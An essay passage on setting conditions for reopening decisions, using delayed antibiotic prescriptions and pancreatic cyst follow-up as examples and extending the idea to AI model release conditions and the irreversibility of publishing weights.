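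Delayed prescriptions apply this idea. A doctor who expects a sore throat or cough to clear up prescribes antibiotics for the patient to take only if the symptoms get worse or persist. A Cochrane review of trials found that about three in ten of these patients took antibiotics, compared with more than nine in ten of those told to start at once. The patients with delayed prescriptions were almost as satisfied. About one in seven patients given no prescription took antibiotics, so the option to reopen the decision leads to some extra treatment.

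A reopening condition should be strong enough to change the decision. A patient whose chance of disease was 5% before a negative test has a 0.6% chance after it. To raise that to the testing threshold of 1.5%, a new finding must be at least two and a half times as likely in a sick patient as in a well one. The worrisome features of pancreatic cysts may be too weak to meet this standard, since they kept appearing in the Bologna patients with long-stable cysts, none of whom had cancer.

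A developer that releases a model could name similar conditions, such as a published method that defeats the safeguards on most attempts, or a higher score on a dangerous task after users connect new tools to the model. Anthropic and the American government apparently had no such agreed condition when they disagreed about Fable 5's restrictions in June 2026. An agreed standard would have narrowed the dispute to whether a particular method worked, though it would not have prevented it.

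Reopening a decision helps only if someone is watching for the warning sign and acting on it can still do some good. If a pancreatic cancer shows its first sign after it has spread, late treatment recovers almost nothing, so the option to reopen hardly changes the thresholds. The same applies to publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them.
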